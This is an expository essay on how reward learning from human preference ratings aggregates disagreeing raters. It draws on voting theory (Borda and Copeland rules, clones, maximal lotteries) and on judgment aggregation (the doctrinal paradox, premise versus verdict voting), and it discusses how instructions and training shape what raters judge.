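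A's average win rate is (0.6 + 0.6)/2 = 0.6, B's is (0.4 + 1)/2 = 0.7, and C's is (0.4 + 0)/2 = 0.2. The model reproduces all three averages but mispredicts the win rate for every pair. It scores B 0.31 points above A, so it predicts that most people prefer B to A. With β at 5, a setting that pushes hard for high scores, training would multiply the odds of B relative to A by about 4.6.

C has this effect because the consequence raters place it between B and A. The 40% who judge consequences now put B two places above A, while the 60% who judge style put A one place above B, and 0.4 × 2 is more than 0.6 × 1. This effect depends entirely on which third answer the developers included, and doesn't show how strongly the consequence raters feel. If the developers had instead added D, an elegant answer that advises confronting the partner in public, style raters would rank the answers A, D, B and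 consequence raters would rank them B, A, D. A's average win rate would then be 0.8 and B's 0.4.

*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues, 2025) uses the same pattern of rankings for five people choosing a favourite colour. Blue beats red by three votes to two, but red wins under the Borda rule once green is an option. Style raters who understood the rule could exploit it by falsely ranking C above B. A would then win again, with 0.6 to C's 0.5 and B's 0.4. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that Borda voting is known to reward this kind of misreporting.

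Reward learning can even reject an answer that both the majority and the average favour. In another example from Siththaranjan and colleagues, 60% of people value one answer at 10 and the rest value it at 0. 90% value a safer answer at 3, and the others value it at 1. Everybody values a third, dull answer at 2. The first answer has the highest average value, at 6 compared with 2.8 and 2, and 60% of people prefer it to each of the others. But 90% prefer the safer answer to the dull one, so the safer answer has an average win rate of 0.65, compared with 0.6 for the first, and gets the highest score.

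The third answer does not need to be common. Shirali and colleagues describe two equally large groups that strongly disagree about two answers. Increasing a third answer's share of the sampled candidates from 2% to 4% changes which of the two ranks higher. They also looked for real examples in Pew Research Center surveys. In one, 5,101 people said how likely they were to consider buying an electric vehicle, choosing from four options that ran from very likely to not at all likely. The third option had the highest Borda score, while the fourth had the highest average score across political groups. Moderate changes to the sampling rates produced a different Borda winner. Each participant picked only one option, so the researchers had to infer how participants would have compared the others.

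The same weakness affects public rankings of chatbots, which often use Bradley–Terry scores. *Leaderboard Hacking* (2026) found that choosing which other models to enter can raise a model's position. It proposes weighting the comparisons differently to limit this.

### Copies that differ only in style

Developers usually sample candidate answers from a language model, and many of these answers tend to repeat the same advice in slightly different words. Voting theorists call near-identical candidates clones, and adding clones can change the result under the Borda rule.

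In the earlier example, A beats B by 60 to 40. If we add a copy of B that gives the same advice in clumsier words, style raters rank the copy last, while consequence raters see no difference between B and the copy and choose between them at random. A wins 60% of the time against both. B wins 40% of the time against A and 80% against its copy, so its average win rate is also 60%. With a second clumsy copy, B's average rises to 67% and it overtakes A, because style raters prefer B to each copy.

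Procaccia and colleagues tested this effect with descriptions of Paris. They used an AI model to write the descriptions and to simulate three types of rater, who cared to different degrees about food, art and romance. A standard reward model scored romance highest, but art scored highest after the team added near-duplicates to the data. The team designed the case to demonstrate the problem and did not measure how often it occurs in practice.

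Their solution weights each answer by how different it is from the others. It treats every possible answer as a point in a space where similar answers are close together. An answer's weight is the share of that space closer to it than to any other candidate, so near-duplicates split one weight between them. In the Paris test, this kept the scores for the three topics roughly the same after the team added the duplicates.

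The correction works less well when raters judge at different levels, because answers that are duplicates at one level may be distinct at another. Suppose the similarity measure compares only the advice, so that B and its clumsy copies share the weight of one answer. A now stays ahead after one copy, ties with B after two and loses after three, so the correction delays the reversal by only one copy. The mathematical guarantee holds only if all raters value near-duplicates almost equally, and here the style raters don't. If the measure also compared wording, the copies would count as more distinct and the correction would be smaller. Halpern and colleagues note more generally that developers still have to decide which answers count as close.

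### Reducing the ratings to majority votes

Many developers record only the majority's choice for each pair. According to Halpern and colleagues, this makes reward learning follow the **Copeland rule**, which ranks each answer by how many others it beats in a majority vote. A beats B and C, and B beats only C, so the order is A, B, C. Adding C no longer makes B the winner, and neither does adding clumsy copies of B.

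However, A, B, C is just the style raters' ranking. When more than half the raters judge at one level and agree with each other, the other raters' ratings have no effect on the majority labels.

Majority preferences can also form a cycle. Suppose a third of raters judge at each level, the style and consequence raters keep their rankings, and the value raters rank C, A, B. Two-thirds of raters then prefer A to B, two-thirds prefer B to C, and two-thirds prefer C to A. Each answer wins one contest, so all three get equal scores. Adding a clumsier version of C would break the tie, because it would lose to B and C but beat A, leaving A with a lower score than either B or C.

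Maura-Rivero and colleagues recommend maximal lotteries, which choose answers at random, with probabilities set so that no alternative beats the lottery on average in a majority vote. This method would choose A every time in the main example and each answer a third of the time in the circular example. Gölz and colleagues found that it has the smallest possible worst-case loss of average benefit. But it uses only the pooled votes, so it does not distinguish a majority that prefers A for its effects from one that prefers A only for its style.

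### Pooling helpfulness with harmlessness

Developers can also create a mismatch by merging ratings they collected for different purposes. Siththaranjan and colleagues studied this as one case of **hidden context**, their term for anything that affects ratings but is missing from the reward model's input, such as who the rater is, what day it is or which objective the rater had in mind. They note that annotators who interpret instructions differently "may be labeling according to different objectives implicitly", which comes close to describing a level mismatch.

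The experiment used Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset. Raters had judged which answer was more helpful and honest for some pairs of answers, and which was more harmful for others. When a reward model is trained on both sets, its input doesn't include which question the rater answered.

At first, the models could infer the objective from the prompt, because most harmlessness prompts were attempts to provoke bad behaviour and most helpfulness prompts were ordinary requests. The team therefore used GPT-3.5 to relabel a random half of the data according to the opposite objective. The new labels were fairly noisy: when GPT-3.5 used the same objective as the human raters, its labels matched theirs only 63% of the time. Although the relabelling made the data less like the original dataset, it brought the experiment closer to a level mismatch, in which people judge the same kind of prompt differently.

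The team then proposed **distributional preference learning**, in which a reward model gives each answer a range of possible scores. One version describes the range by a mean μ and a standard deviation σ. The model's predicted chance that a rater prefers answer a to answer b is

Φ((μₐ − μ_b) / √(σₐ² + σ_b²))

where Φ is the standard normal curve's cumulative probability. Another version spreads probability over ten fixed scores.

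Developers can use the ranges cautiously by ranking answers by their 1st percentile, the score an answer has a 1% chance of falling below. If a harmful answer has a mean score of 1 and a standard deviation of 1, its 1st percentile is −1.33. A safe answer with a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.2 has a 1st percentile of 0.03, so it ranks higher despite its lower mean.

The test used 187 jailbreak prompts, which are written to trick a chatbot into giving harmful help. Each had one safe answer and one harmful one. The table also shows how often each model matched human raters' judgments of helpfulness on ordinary prompts.

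| Reward model | Training ratings | Preferred the harmful answer | Agreed on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Standard | Harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Standard | Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Mean and standard deviation | Both | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Mean and standard deviation, used cautiously | Both | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Ten fixed scores | Both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
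| Ten fixed scores, used cautiously | Both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The distributional models did worse than the standard one on jailbreaks until the team used them cautiously. The best cautious model then nearly halved the standard model's rate of preferring harmful answers, but lost two percentage points on helpfulness.

The ranges also helped to detect the mixture. The team calculated the share of the variation in scores that came from differences between answers rather than from the range for each answer. For the version with a mean and standard deviation, the share was 0.89 for helpfulness ratings, 0.77 for harmlessness ratings and 0.53 for both together. For the other version, it was 0.63, 0.53 and 0.41. A developer with an unfamiliar dataset would find such a number hard to interpret, since even the two unmixed sets differed quite a lot. A wide range also doesn't show whether people judged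 at different levels or held different values.

Later methods try to model the groups. *AllotNet* (2026), which models how people allocate humanitarian aid, cites the Borda theorem as a reason not to fit a single score, and instead uses several sets of weights and chooses between them using recorded information. Other researchers have built mixtures of reward models or tried to infer the missing context. However, according to *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026), comparisons of two answers are not enough to identify hidden types of rater.

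### Whether one rating per pair solves the problem

Reward learning works surprisingly well given how easily it can overrule a majority. *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF* (Xiao, Shi and colleagues, 2025) suggests that this is because of how developers collect ratings. To save money, developers usually pay only one person to judge each pair. Every comparison then has a result of 100 to 0, so an answer's average win rate is the share of its comparisons that it won, which makes the Borda and Copeland rules the same.

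Under this assumption, Xiao and colleagues prove that reward learning reproduces the ranking in the recorded choices if that ranking is consistent, and gives the highest score to an answer that wins all its comparisons. For datasets with several raters per pair, they recommend first converting the ratings to majority votes, which restores these guarantees. They call the guarantees of ordinary reward learning "largely incidental" because they depend on developers not paying for several ratings per pair.

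The assumption limits only the number of raters per pair, so mixing levels does not break it. The theorem therefore still holds, but the "majority" for each pair is now one person. Suppose a different randomly chosen rater judges each of the three pairs in the main example. The recorded choices have a 36% chance of giving the order A, B, C, which the majority of all raters would choose, a 40% chance of putting B first, and a 24% chance of forming a circle, so that all three answers tie. Reward learning would follow the recorded choices in each case.

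If one person ranks all the answers to a prompt, the preferences are less likely to be circular, but the ranking still depends on whether that person judges style or consequences.

The theorem also treats each prompt separately, while a reward model learns from many prompts at once. Suppose thousands of prompts each have a polished but evasive answer, a gentle one and a blunt one, with a single rater for each pair. The model cannot memorise every choice, so it learns how often polished answers beat gentle ones across all the prompts. This restores the 60–40 split and therefore the Borda result. One rating per pair protects the majority only if the model does not generalise, but developers train reward models to generalise.

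Generalising can cause other failures. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Micha, 2025) considers reward models that score an answer by a weighted sum of its features. Such models can fail to follow consistent majorities, and can even rank an answer below one that every rater considers worse. Modern reward models are more flexible, but Halpern and colleagues report that the second failure also occurs in richer kinds of model.

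Xiao and colleagues propose a further test: whether a chatbot's answers reflect the preferences of different groups in proportion to their size. In the main example, a chatbot that passed would give A 60% of the time and B 40%. They prove that standard reward learning can fail this test. A chatbot that passed it would be fairer to people who want different things, but on the friend question it would preserve a split that may exist only because nobody told the raters what to judge.

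## Voting on reasons and voting on verdicts

Borda scores and majority labels start from raters' overall choices. Developers could instead ask raters about each quality separately, take a vote on each, and derive the overall verdict from the results. This can reverse the outcome even when every rater reasons consistently. The theory of **judgment aggregation**, which studies how groups can combine yes-or-no judgements on connected questions, explains why.

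### The doctrinal paradox

Suppose three raters agree that an answer is acceptable only if it is both accurate and harmless. They judge one answer as follows.

| | Accurate? | Harmless? | Acceptable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Rater 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Rater 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each rater's opinions fit the rule, but the majority opinions taken together break it. Most raters think the answer is accurate and most think it is harmless, yet most would reject it. This can happen because only rater 1 thinks it is both accurate and harmless.

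The legal scholars Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager noticed the problem in courts with several judges, and Kornhauser later named it the **doctrinal paradox**. It arose at the US Supreme Court in *Arizona v. Fulminante*, a case about whether a trial had to be revised because of an allegedly coerced confession. The law required this if the confession was coerced and had affected the outcome. *Logics for Modelling Collective Attitudes* (Porello, 2017) illustrates the case with the votes of three of the nine justices, which have the same pattern as the table.

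Camps, Mora and Saumell (2010) point out in *A General Method for Deciding about Logically Constrained Issues* that circular majorities are a version of the same problem. Anyone who prefers A to B and B to C should also prefer A to C, so those three judgements are connected much as accuracy, harmlessness and acceptability are.

### Adding a level mismatch

Now suppose the form asks only whether the answer is acceptable, and rater 2 takes this to mean accurate. Rater 2 says yes, and a two-to-one vote against the answer becomes a two-to-one vote in favour, although nobody has changed their mind about anything in the table. If rater 3 then considers only harmlessness, the vote in favour becomes unanimous, even though two of the three raters believe the answer has a serious fault.

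This is a level mismatch if rater 2 is only checking the text against a reference book while the others are also considering what a reader might do with it. When the rule requires both qualities, a rater who ignores one may vote yes instead of no, but never no instead of yes, so this kind of mismatch can only make the panel more lenient.

In this example, the mismatched vote happens to give the same result as voting on accuracy and harmlessness separately, but it won't always. If all three raters thought an answer was accurate but harmful, and two of them judged only its accuracy, it would pass by two votes to one, whereas a separate vote on harmlessness would reject it unanimously.

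### Why a cleverer voting rule does not help

Majority voting might seem to be the culprit, but other rules have the same problem. List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, consider a group that has to judge two independent statements, the claim that both are true, and the denial of that claim. They set three conditions for the voting rule:

- It works for every possible combination of opinions, provided each person's own opinions are consistent and complete (universal domain).
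- It gives the same result whoever holds each opinion (anonymity).
- It treats all statements alike, so that the group's judgement on a statement depends only on who accepts that statement, and depends on it in the same way for every statement (systematicity).

They also require the group's judgements to meet the same standards as an individual's. The group must take a position on every statement, must not contradict itself, and must accept whatever follows from the statements it has accepted. List and Pettit prove that no rule can meet all these requirements.

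The example of the three raters shows why this holds for a group of three. Two raters accept "the answer is accurate", two accept "the answer is harmless", and two accept "the answer is not both". The rule must ignore who cast each vote and treat all statements alike, so the group must either accept all three statements or reject all three. Accepting all three is a contradiction. If the group rejects all three, then rejecting "not both" commits it to accepting that the answer is both accurate and harmless, and therefore that it is accurate, which the group has also rejected.

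A group therefore has to give something up. The first option is to hope that awkward combinations of opinions do not occur. List and Pettit describe one condition that rules them out. It holds when people can be lined up so that, for every statement, everyone who accepts it is on one side of everyone who rejects it. Raters who differed only in strictness would meet this condition if, for example, harmlessness were always the harder test to pass. Lenient raters would accept both statements, moderate ones only accuracy, and strict ones neither. The paradox requires at least one rater who doubts only the accuracy and another who doubts only the harmlessness, and a group whose members judge at different levels could easily include both.

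Another option is to give one person the final say, which breaks anonymity. A third is to require more than a simple majority and accept that some questions will stay open. With three connected questions, requiring more than two-thirds support for every judgement prevents contradictions. A panel of three would then have to be unanimous, and our raters are not unanimous about anything, so they would reach no verdict.

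The last practical option is to treat some statements differently from others. In the **premise-based procedure**, or premise voting, the group votes on accuracy and harmlessness, then derives its verdict from the results, ignoring what most people think about the verdict itself. In the **conclusion-based procedure**, or verdict voting, people vote only on whether the answer is acceptable, and the group takes no position on the reasons.

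### Premise voting is the more lenient method

Camps and colleagues show how the two procedures are related. Let x be the share of raters who accept both premises, y the share who accept only accuracy, and z the share who accept only harmlessness. An answer passes under verdict voting if x is more than half. It passes under premise voting if x + y and x + z are both more than half. Since y and z cannot be negative, every answer that passes under verdict voting also passes under premise voting, but the reverse isn't true.

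When there are more than two criteria, a panel that votes on each one separately can approve an answer that every member would reject. Developers might not expect this, since checking each quality separately sounds more rigorous. List and Pettit imagine three employees deciding whether to give up a pay rise to buy a safety device. They agree to do so only if the danger is serious, the device is effective and the loss of pay is bearable. Each employee rejects a different one of these premises, so all three oppose the plan, yet each premise passes by two votes to one.

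### Which method is right more often

If accuracy and harmlessness are matters of fact, one can ask which procedure gives the correct verdict more often. The usual approach extends the Condorcet jury theorem, which says that a majority of independent voters becomes more reliable as the group grows, if each voter is right more than half the time. *Complex Collective Decisions and the Probability of Collective Inconsistencies* (List, 2002) models each person as having a fixed chance of judging each premise correctly, independently of all other judgements.

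If three raters are each right about each premise with probability 0.8, the chance that at least two are right about a given premise is 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 + 0.8³ = 0.896. When the answer is accurate and harmless, premise voting approves it if both majorities are right, which has probability 0.896² = 0.803. Under verdict voting, a rater approves the answer only if they judge both premises correctly, which has probability 0.8² = 0.64. The chance that at least two raters do so is 3 × 0.64² × 0.36 + 0.64³ = 0.705. The same method gives the other rows of this table.

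| The answer is really | Premise voting is right | Verdict voting is right |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate and harmless | 80.3% | 70.5% |
| Faulty in one respect | 90.7% | 93.1% |
| Inaccurate and harmful | 98.9% | 99.5% |

Premise voting is clearly better at recognising good answers, and verdict voting is slightly better at rejecting bad ones. Which one to use depends on how common good answers are and on whether it is worse to reject a good answer or accept a bad one.

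Alabert and Farré (2018), in *The doctrinal paradox*, work this out for any odd number of raters. They compare the chance of rejecting a good answer with the chance of approving an answer with one fault, since an answer with two faults is less likely to be approved. If the two mistakes have equal weight, premise voting is better for every group size and every level of competence between 0.5 and 1. If wrongly approving an answer is worse, verdict voting can be better. With three raters who are right 80% of the time, it is better once a wrongful approval counts more than four times as much as a wrongful rejection. With more raters, the ratio has to be higher.

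A developer would probably not weight the mistakes so unequally for a question about a film. But approving a dangerous answer about mixing medicines could easily be more than four times as bad as rejecting a good one, so verdict voting might be the safer choice there. A developer who prefers premise voting for other reasons could instead require a larger majority on harmlessness.

Both methods do badly when the list of premises is long. If an answer meets all ten required criteria, three raters who are each right 80% of the time on each criterion would approve it only 33% of the time under premise voting and 3% under verdict voting. Few developers would require a perfect score on ten criteria, but the example shows how quickly small errors accumulate under a strict rule.

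### Being right for the right reasons

A panel can correctly reject an answer for the wrong reasons. Bovens and Rabinowicz (2006), in *Democratic answers to complex questions*, therefore distinguish between reaching the correct verdict and reaching it for the right reasons. They find that premise voting is always better for reaching the correct verdict for the right reasons, while verdict voting is sometimes better if only the verdict matters.

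With our three raters, premise voting gets both premises right 80.3% of the time, regardless of whether the answer is accurate or harmful. When an answer is both inaccurate and harmful, premise voting rejects it 98.9% of the time, but in almost a fifth of cases it does so while wrongly clearing the answer of one fault. The comparable figure for verdict voting is 70.5%, which is how often a majority of raters each judge both premises correctly.

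In *Judgment aggregation and the problem of tracking the truth*, Hartmann and Sprenger (2011) think this comparison was unfair to the rival of premise voting, because it required more than half the group to share one complete set of opinions and counted the result as wrong if no set had that much support. They let the most popular set win instead, and premise voting still performed better. They also dropped the earlier model's assumption that the premises are equally likely to be true and independent of each other.

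A correct decision does not always need correct reasons. Hartmann and Sprenger give the example of a city council that rejects a new harbour because it expects the project to lose money. If the harbour would have been profitable but would have damaged a marine reserve, the council made the right decision by luck, and may not mind that its reason was wrong. A mistaken reason matters more when an employer turns down an unsuitable applicant, because the applicant can contest the decision.

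Ratings of AI answers are often closer to the second case. If the ratings are used only to keep a bad answer out of a set of good examples, the reason for rejecting it doesn't matter. But developers who train separate reward models for accuracy and harm, or who want to know what to fix, need the reasons to be correct.

### What a mismatch does to these figures

The calculations so far assume that every rater under verdict voting considers both premises. The next table drops that assumption and supposes that some of the three raters judge only accuracy. They are all still right about each premise 80% of the time. (These figures extend List's model, which does not itself include such raters.)

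| Procedure | Good answer passes | Accurate but harmful answer passes |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict voting, all consider both premises | 70.5% | 6.9% |
| Verdict voting, one judges only accuracy | 77.8% | 24.1% |
| Verdict voting, two judge only accuracy | 84.5% | 69.1% |
| Verdict voting, all judge only accuracy | 89.6% | 89.6% |
| Premise voting | 80.3% | 9.3% |

The number of harmful answers that pass more than triples when a single rater overlooks harm. That rater also makes the panel look better on good answers, so developers who tested their raters mainly on good answers could mistake the problem for an improvement.

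Premise voting's figures stay the same because every rater answers a direct question about harm. This is probably the best argument for premise voting in this setting, and it differs from the one in the judgment aggregation literature, where everyone already considers every premise. Premise voting does depend on raters judging each question separately, which a rater who already likes the answer may not do.

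### How often the paradox occurs

The two procedures give different verdicts exactly when the paradox occurs, so its frequency determines how often the choice between them matters. The simplest assumption is that each rater is equally likely to hold any of the four possible pairs of opinions. With three raters, the paradox needs one who accepts both premises, one who accepts only accuracy and one who accepts only harmlessness. Six of the 64 possible combinations meet this condition, so the paradox has a 9.4% chance of occurring. List calculates that the figure rises to 21.6% for 11 people and approaches 25% for very large groups.

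In large groups, a small change in the assumed share of people who accept both premises can greatly change the chance of a paradox. Suppose 20% of people accept only the first premise and 20% only the second. In a group of 1,501, the chance of a paradox is 78% if 49% of people accept both premises, but 22% if 51% do. List shows that, as the group grows, the paradox becomes almost certain if each premise has majority support in the population but fewer than half of people accept both. Its probability approaches zero if more than half accept both, or if either premise lacks majority support.

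When both premises are true and each rater is right about each with probability p, a rater accepts both with probability p², which is more than half only if p is above about 0.707. Large groups of raters who are right, say, 65% of the time will therefore nearly always reject a good answer under verdict voting, even though they correctly approve each premise. When at least one premise is false, the paradox disappears in large groups as long as raters are better than chance.

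These assumptions are artificial because they give every person the same probabilities. Liu and Xia (2021), in *The Smoothed Likelihood of Doctrinal Paradox*, let people differ and let their underlying opinions be related in any way, adding only some independent randomness to each person's vote. They then look for the best and worst cases. For a rule like ours, which depends on two premises, they find that the chance of a paradox in large groups either falls exponentially as the group grows or stays above some fixed level. The paradox vanishes in one of their examples, where between 64% and 70% of people tend to accept both premises, but persists in another, where no more than 32% do.

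Panels of AI raters are usually too small for results about large groups to be much use. If three raters are right 80% of the time about a good answer, the chance of a paradox is 9.8%, which is the gap between 80.3% and 70.5% in the earlier table. If they are right 95% of the time, the chance falls to 1.2%. The paradox should therefore be rare for easy questions and fairly common for difficult ones.

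Real ratings may contain fewer paradoxes than these models predict. List notes that the paradox becomes much less likely if a person's judgements on the two premises tend to be right or wrong together, and impossible if they always are. A wrong dose in a medical answer is both inaccurate and harmful, so a rater who misses the mistake will probably misjudge both premises. Raters who choose their scores to match a favourite response will also produce few paradoxes, but in that case agreement between the two procedures does not show that either works.

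Liu and Xia wrote in 2021 that a lack of datasets had limited research on how often the paradox occurs in practice. They attributed this lack to courts and similar bodies making few decisions and often keeping the details private. Preference datasets such as MultiPref could help, although MultiPref's raters compared two answers and had no fixed rule for combining the criteria.

### Where the comparison with AI ratings breaks down

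Judges on a court share a legal doctrine that specifies which premises are necessary for the verdict. Raters often have no such doctrine, and they may not want one. One rater might reject any harmful answer, while another might accept a small risk to get useful information. Pan and colleagues found pairs of answers on which MultiPref's raters agreed about every criterion and still chose opposite winners.

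Miller proved in 2008 that a group's decisions can still conflict with its reasons when individuals use different rules to get from reasons to decisions. Miller also proved that only a type of unanimity rule can guarantee consistency, and only for a small class of reasoning methods. But the paradox is harder to interpret when people reason differently, because two raters who accept both premises and reject the answer may have a third consideration in mind that the form leaves out.

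Premise voting also changes who makes the trade-off. Porello observes that each individual draws the conclusion under verdict voting, while under premise voting the inference happens only at the level of the group. If AI ratings are combined by premise voting, the developers choose the rule and apply it to everyone's judgements. That may be good if they want to enforce a safety standard. It's less appealing if they hired a varied group of raters to learn how people weigh harm against usefulness, because premise voting doesn't collect that information.

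It may be unclear which judgements are the premises. List and Pettit write that "one individual's conclusion may be another's premise". In the friend example, one rater might decide that the candid answer is harmful and therefore unacceptable. Another might start from the verdict, certain that a good adviser would tell the user to speak up, and conclude from it that any harm must be minor.

The yes-or-no format is another simplification. List and Pettit deliberately exclude degrees of confidence, but harm is a matter of degree, and a rater comparing two answers may think one is slightly more accurate and the other much safer. Someone then has to decide how much added safety makes up for a small loss of accuracy, a decision that isn't needed under a rule requiring both qualities.

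The accuracy calculations do not work for some value-level judgements. Whether a drug dose is correct is a matter of fact, so a rater can be right about it 80% of the time. Predictions about harm are also true or false, though often nobody finds out which. But there may be no comparable fact about whether honesty to the user matters more than respect for the user's own judgement, and if there is, nobody can use it to measure raters' competence. More raters would give developers a better estimate of how many people favour honesty, but the jury theorem would give them no reason to think the majority was correct.

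## Telling raters what to judge

Raters may judge at different levels because nobody has told them which one to use. A developer could address this by replacing "Which answer do you prefer?" with "Which answer is more honest?", writing detailed guidelines, or training raters until they all apply the same standard. These methods assume that the developer should choose the level, but whether that is right depends on the raters' role.

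### Who may set the level

*Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) describes three roles that raters can play. Under **extension**, they try to answer as the designers would. Under **evidence**, they supply information the designers lack, either about a fact, such as whether a medicine's dose is correct, or about what a community believes or prefers. Under **authority**, they have some right to decide how a chatbot behaves because they represent the public.

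Coyne does not discuss levels of judgement, but each role has different implications for who may set them. Under extension, the designers may set them, so if they wanted a verdict on tone and a rater judged honesty, she made a mistake and they can overrule her. When raters supply evidence about a fact, the fact determines what they should look at. When they supply evidence about a community, they should judge at the level the community does, even if they would choose another. Under authority, deciding whether honesty matters more than tone may be part of the raters' job, so a developer who fixes the level in advance takes that decision away from them.

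The raters' role also determines what disagreement means. OpenAI's researchers wrote that their InstructGPT project aligned the model to their own preferences, and when choosing raters they generally avoided people who agreed with them less than 75% of the time. Screening raters this way makes sense under extension, but under authority it would remove the independent opinions the developers were supposed to consult. Anthropic's researchers mostly let raters interpret "helpful" and "harmless" as they saw fit, which Coyne classes as evidence.

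Coyne recommends splitting ratings into separate qualities and choosing the raters' role for each. Designers can reasonably decide on a chatbot's style. Raters with relevant knowledge should judge whether a dose is correct, and a representative sample should decide whether a chatbot takes sides in a political controversy. These roles roughly match the three levels, with designers deciding the surface, evidence used to judge consequences, and either designers or the public choosing between contested values.

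Vague instructions can mix raters' roles as well as levels of abstraction. InstructGPT's raters had to make sure that answers were "helpful, truthful, and harmless". Coyne points out that a rater could take this as a request to apply company policy, her own standards or her community's, and suggests that such confusion may partly explain why raters often disagree. A rater told to judge honesty may still not know whose idea of honesty to use. Coyne's argument is conceptual, and Coyne calls for experiments on how instructions change raters' approach to their task.

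### Guidelines that impose one view

Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021), in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, distinguish descriptive instructions, where raters are invited to give their own views, from prescriptive ones, where everyone is asked to apply a single view. In a small experiment, they randomly divided 60 people into three groups and had each group label the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not.

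| Instructions | Average agreement | Agreement beyond chance (1 is perfect) |
|---|---|---|
| "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Whether the post meets the criteria for hate speech, with a short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |
| Whether the post meets the criteria for hate speech, with detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |

The figures for the first group imply that raters would have agreed on about 67% of posts by chance, so the 73.9% agreement is only about 7 points better than chance.

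Detailed guidelines greatly increased agreement, but people who received the short definition agreed no more than those who gave their personal feelings. These two groups also did not differ systematically in which posts divided their members. Developers often give chatbot raters little more than a named quality and a sentence or two about it, so those raters probably fall back on their own views.

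In the experiment, raters answered a single yes-or-no question about short posts. A guideline on hate speech can list protected groups and typical insults, but it's much harder to write one for good advice about a friend's cheating partner. Röttger and colleagues also accept that guidelines always have gaps, which raters fill with personal judgement. As an example of how long guidelines can become, they mention 300 pages of Facebook's rules for moderators that a whistleblower shared in 2021.

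A larger study of chatbot answers also suggests that definitions alone have a limited effect. In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues gave 1,095 people in the United States and Germany definitions of five qualities, including toxicity, helpfulness and emotional awareness, then had them rate answers to prompts about gender on five-point scales. Ratings of the same answer differed in 85.3% of cases. This figure overstates the disagreement because it counts a 4 and a 5 as different, and three people choosing ratings at random would differ 96% of the time. Still, even within demographic groups, agreement on toxicity was only 0.33 to 0.44 on a scale where 0 is chance.

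Separate ratings did reveal that 20.8% of the answers participants rated as emotionally aware were also rated as toxic. A single overall score would have hidden this overlap.

### Confident wording and factual errors

Even raters who know exactly what to judge may be unable to stop other qualities from affecting their judgment. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) asked one group to check AI-written summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides for ten kinds of error, such as factual mistakes, repetition and going off topic. Another group rated the overall quality of the same 900 texts by whatever standards they chose.

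Refusing to answer lowered overall scores the most, while factual errors had a much smaller effect. This supports asking raters about accuracy separately, since they seem to give it little weight when judging overall quality.

But the people checking for specific errors were not reliable either. When the researchers showed them a text written for a different request, they correctly marked it as irrelevant, but they also reported more factual errors and self-contradictions, although neither depends on the request. Hosking and colleagues suspect that people form a general impression first, which then influences how they judge each kind of error.

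Their second experiment tested whether tone has a similar effect. The researchers had AI models write some answers "authoritatively, assertively and persuasively" and others in a cautious, uncertain way, without telling the raters. They checked 300 examples themselves to estimate the true error rates. Ordinary raters missed factual errors in general, and missed more in assertive answers. They reported more factual errors in cautious answers than in answers written without special instructions, while the researchers found fewer. The cautious answers tended to be shorter and so made fewer claims that could be wrong.

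These raters were asked to check facts, but the style of the text affected their ratings of accuracy. Checking a fact takes effort, while anyone can tell at once whether an answer sounds confident. The narrower question had changed what the rating was called more than what raters based it on. The data don't distinguish ratings based on a confident tone from those based on careful checking.

The researchers acknowledge that their own labels are not strictly unbiased. They found a correlation of 0.68 between how assertive an answer seemed and its overall score, but this does not show that assertiveness raised the scores, because good answers may seem more assertive. They suggest that trained and properly motivated raters might reduce these problems.

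### Training raters to share a standard

Employers have long trained people to rate others. One method, **frame-of-reference training**, aims to give all raters the same idea of good performance. A trainer explains each quality to be rated and describes behaviour that would earn a high or low score. Trainees then rate a practice example, such as a video of a manager talking to an employee, and the trainer explains what score it should have received and why.

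Roch, Woehr and colleagues (2012), in *Rater training revisited*, combined over four times as many studies as an earlier review from 1994 and concluded that this training makes ratings more accurate. The largest gains were in differential accuracy, which is roughly how well a rater's scores on each quality match the experts' ordering of the people being rated, and in behavioural accuracy, which concerns how well a rater noticed what those people did.

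*Does effectiveness in performance appraisal improve with rater training?* (2019) reports the 1994 review's results for a related method, which teaches raters to observe and remember behaviour. This training improved the accuracy of appraisals by 0.77 standard deviations and the accuracy of observations by 0.49. If accuracy is normally distributed, the average trained rater appraises more accurately than about 78% of untrained raters. However, few studies had tested this method, and one of them was inconclusive.

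The gain in differential accuracy is encouraging because training can apparently change the order in which a rater ranks things, which correcting for harsh or lenient raters cannot do. A rater who judged answers by tone might, after learning what an honest answer looks like, rank the candid answer about the cheating partner above the polished one.

These studies are about employees, though, and they measure accuracy by comparing raters with experts. Training of this kind therefore suits extension, or evidence when there are real experts on the subject. If the experts had confused helpfulness with politeness, successful training would teach raters the same confusion, and they would be scored as accurate for it. If raters are supposed to exercise authority, the training would dictate judgments they are meant to make themselves.

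### Why a list of criteria still leaves a choice

When raters score several criteria, someone has to combine the results. *PRIMEAPE* (Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) is a recent example in seven languages. Fifteen trained annotators compared 2,205 pairs of answers, choosing a winner or a tie on relevance, naturalness, truthfulness, safety and overall quality, and giving a written reason each time.

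In 10.2% of the comparisons, each answer won on at least one specific criterion. Such conflicts might have been more common with fewer ties, which made up 94.6% of the judgements on safety and 72.4% of those on truthfulness. Annotators called a tie on truthfulness in 28.0% of Yoruba comparisons and 98.8% of Spanish ones, even though the two sets used translations of the same instructions. AI models may make more mistakes in Yoruba, or the annotators may have had different ideas of truthfulness. The data can't separate these explanations.

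The overlap between criteria can be much greater. In *Beyond Black-Box Labels*, Rair, Goupil and colleagues (2026) studied a scheme for classifying the selling points in commercial documents. Experts had divided the selling points into three categories, covering performance, user experience and safety, and each category had three yes-or-no criteria. Nearly half of the sentences that fitted any category fitted more than one, so annotators who had to choose a single label needed a rule for breaking ties.

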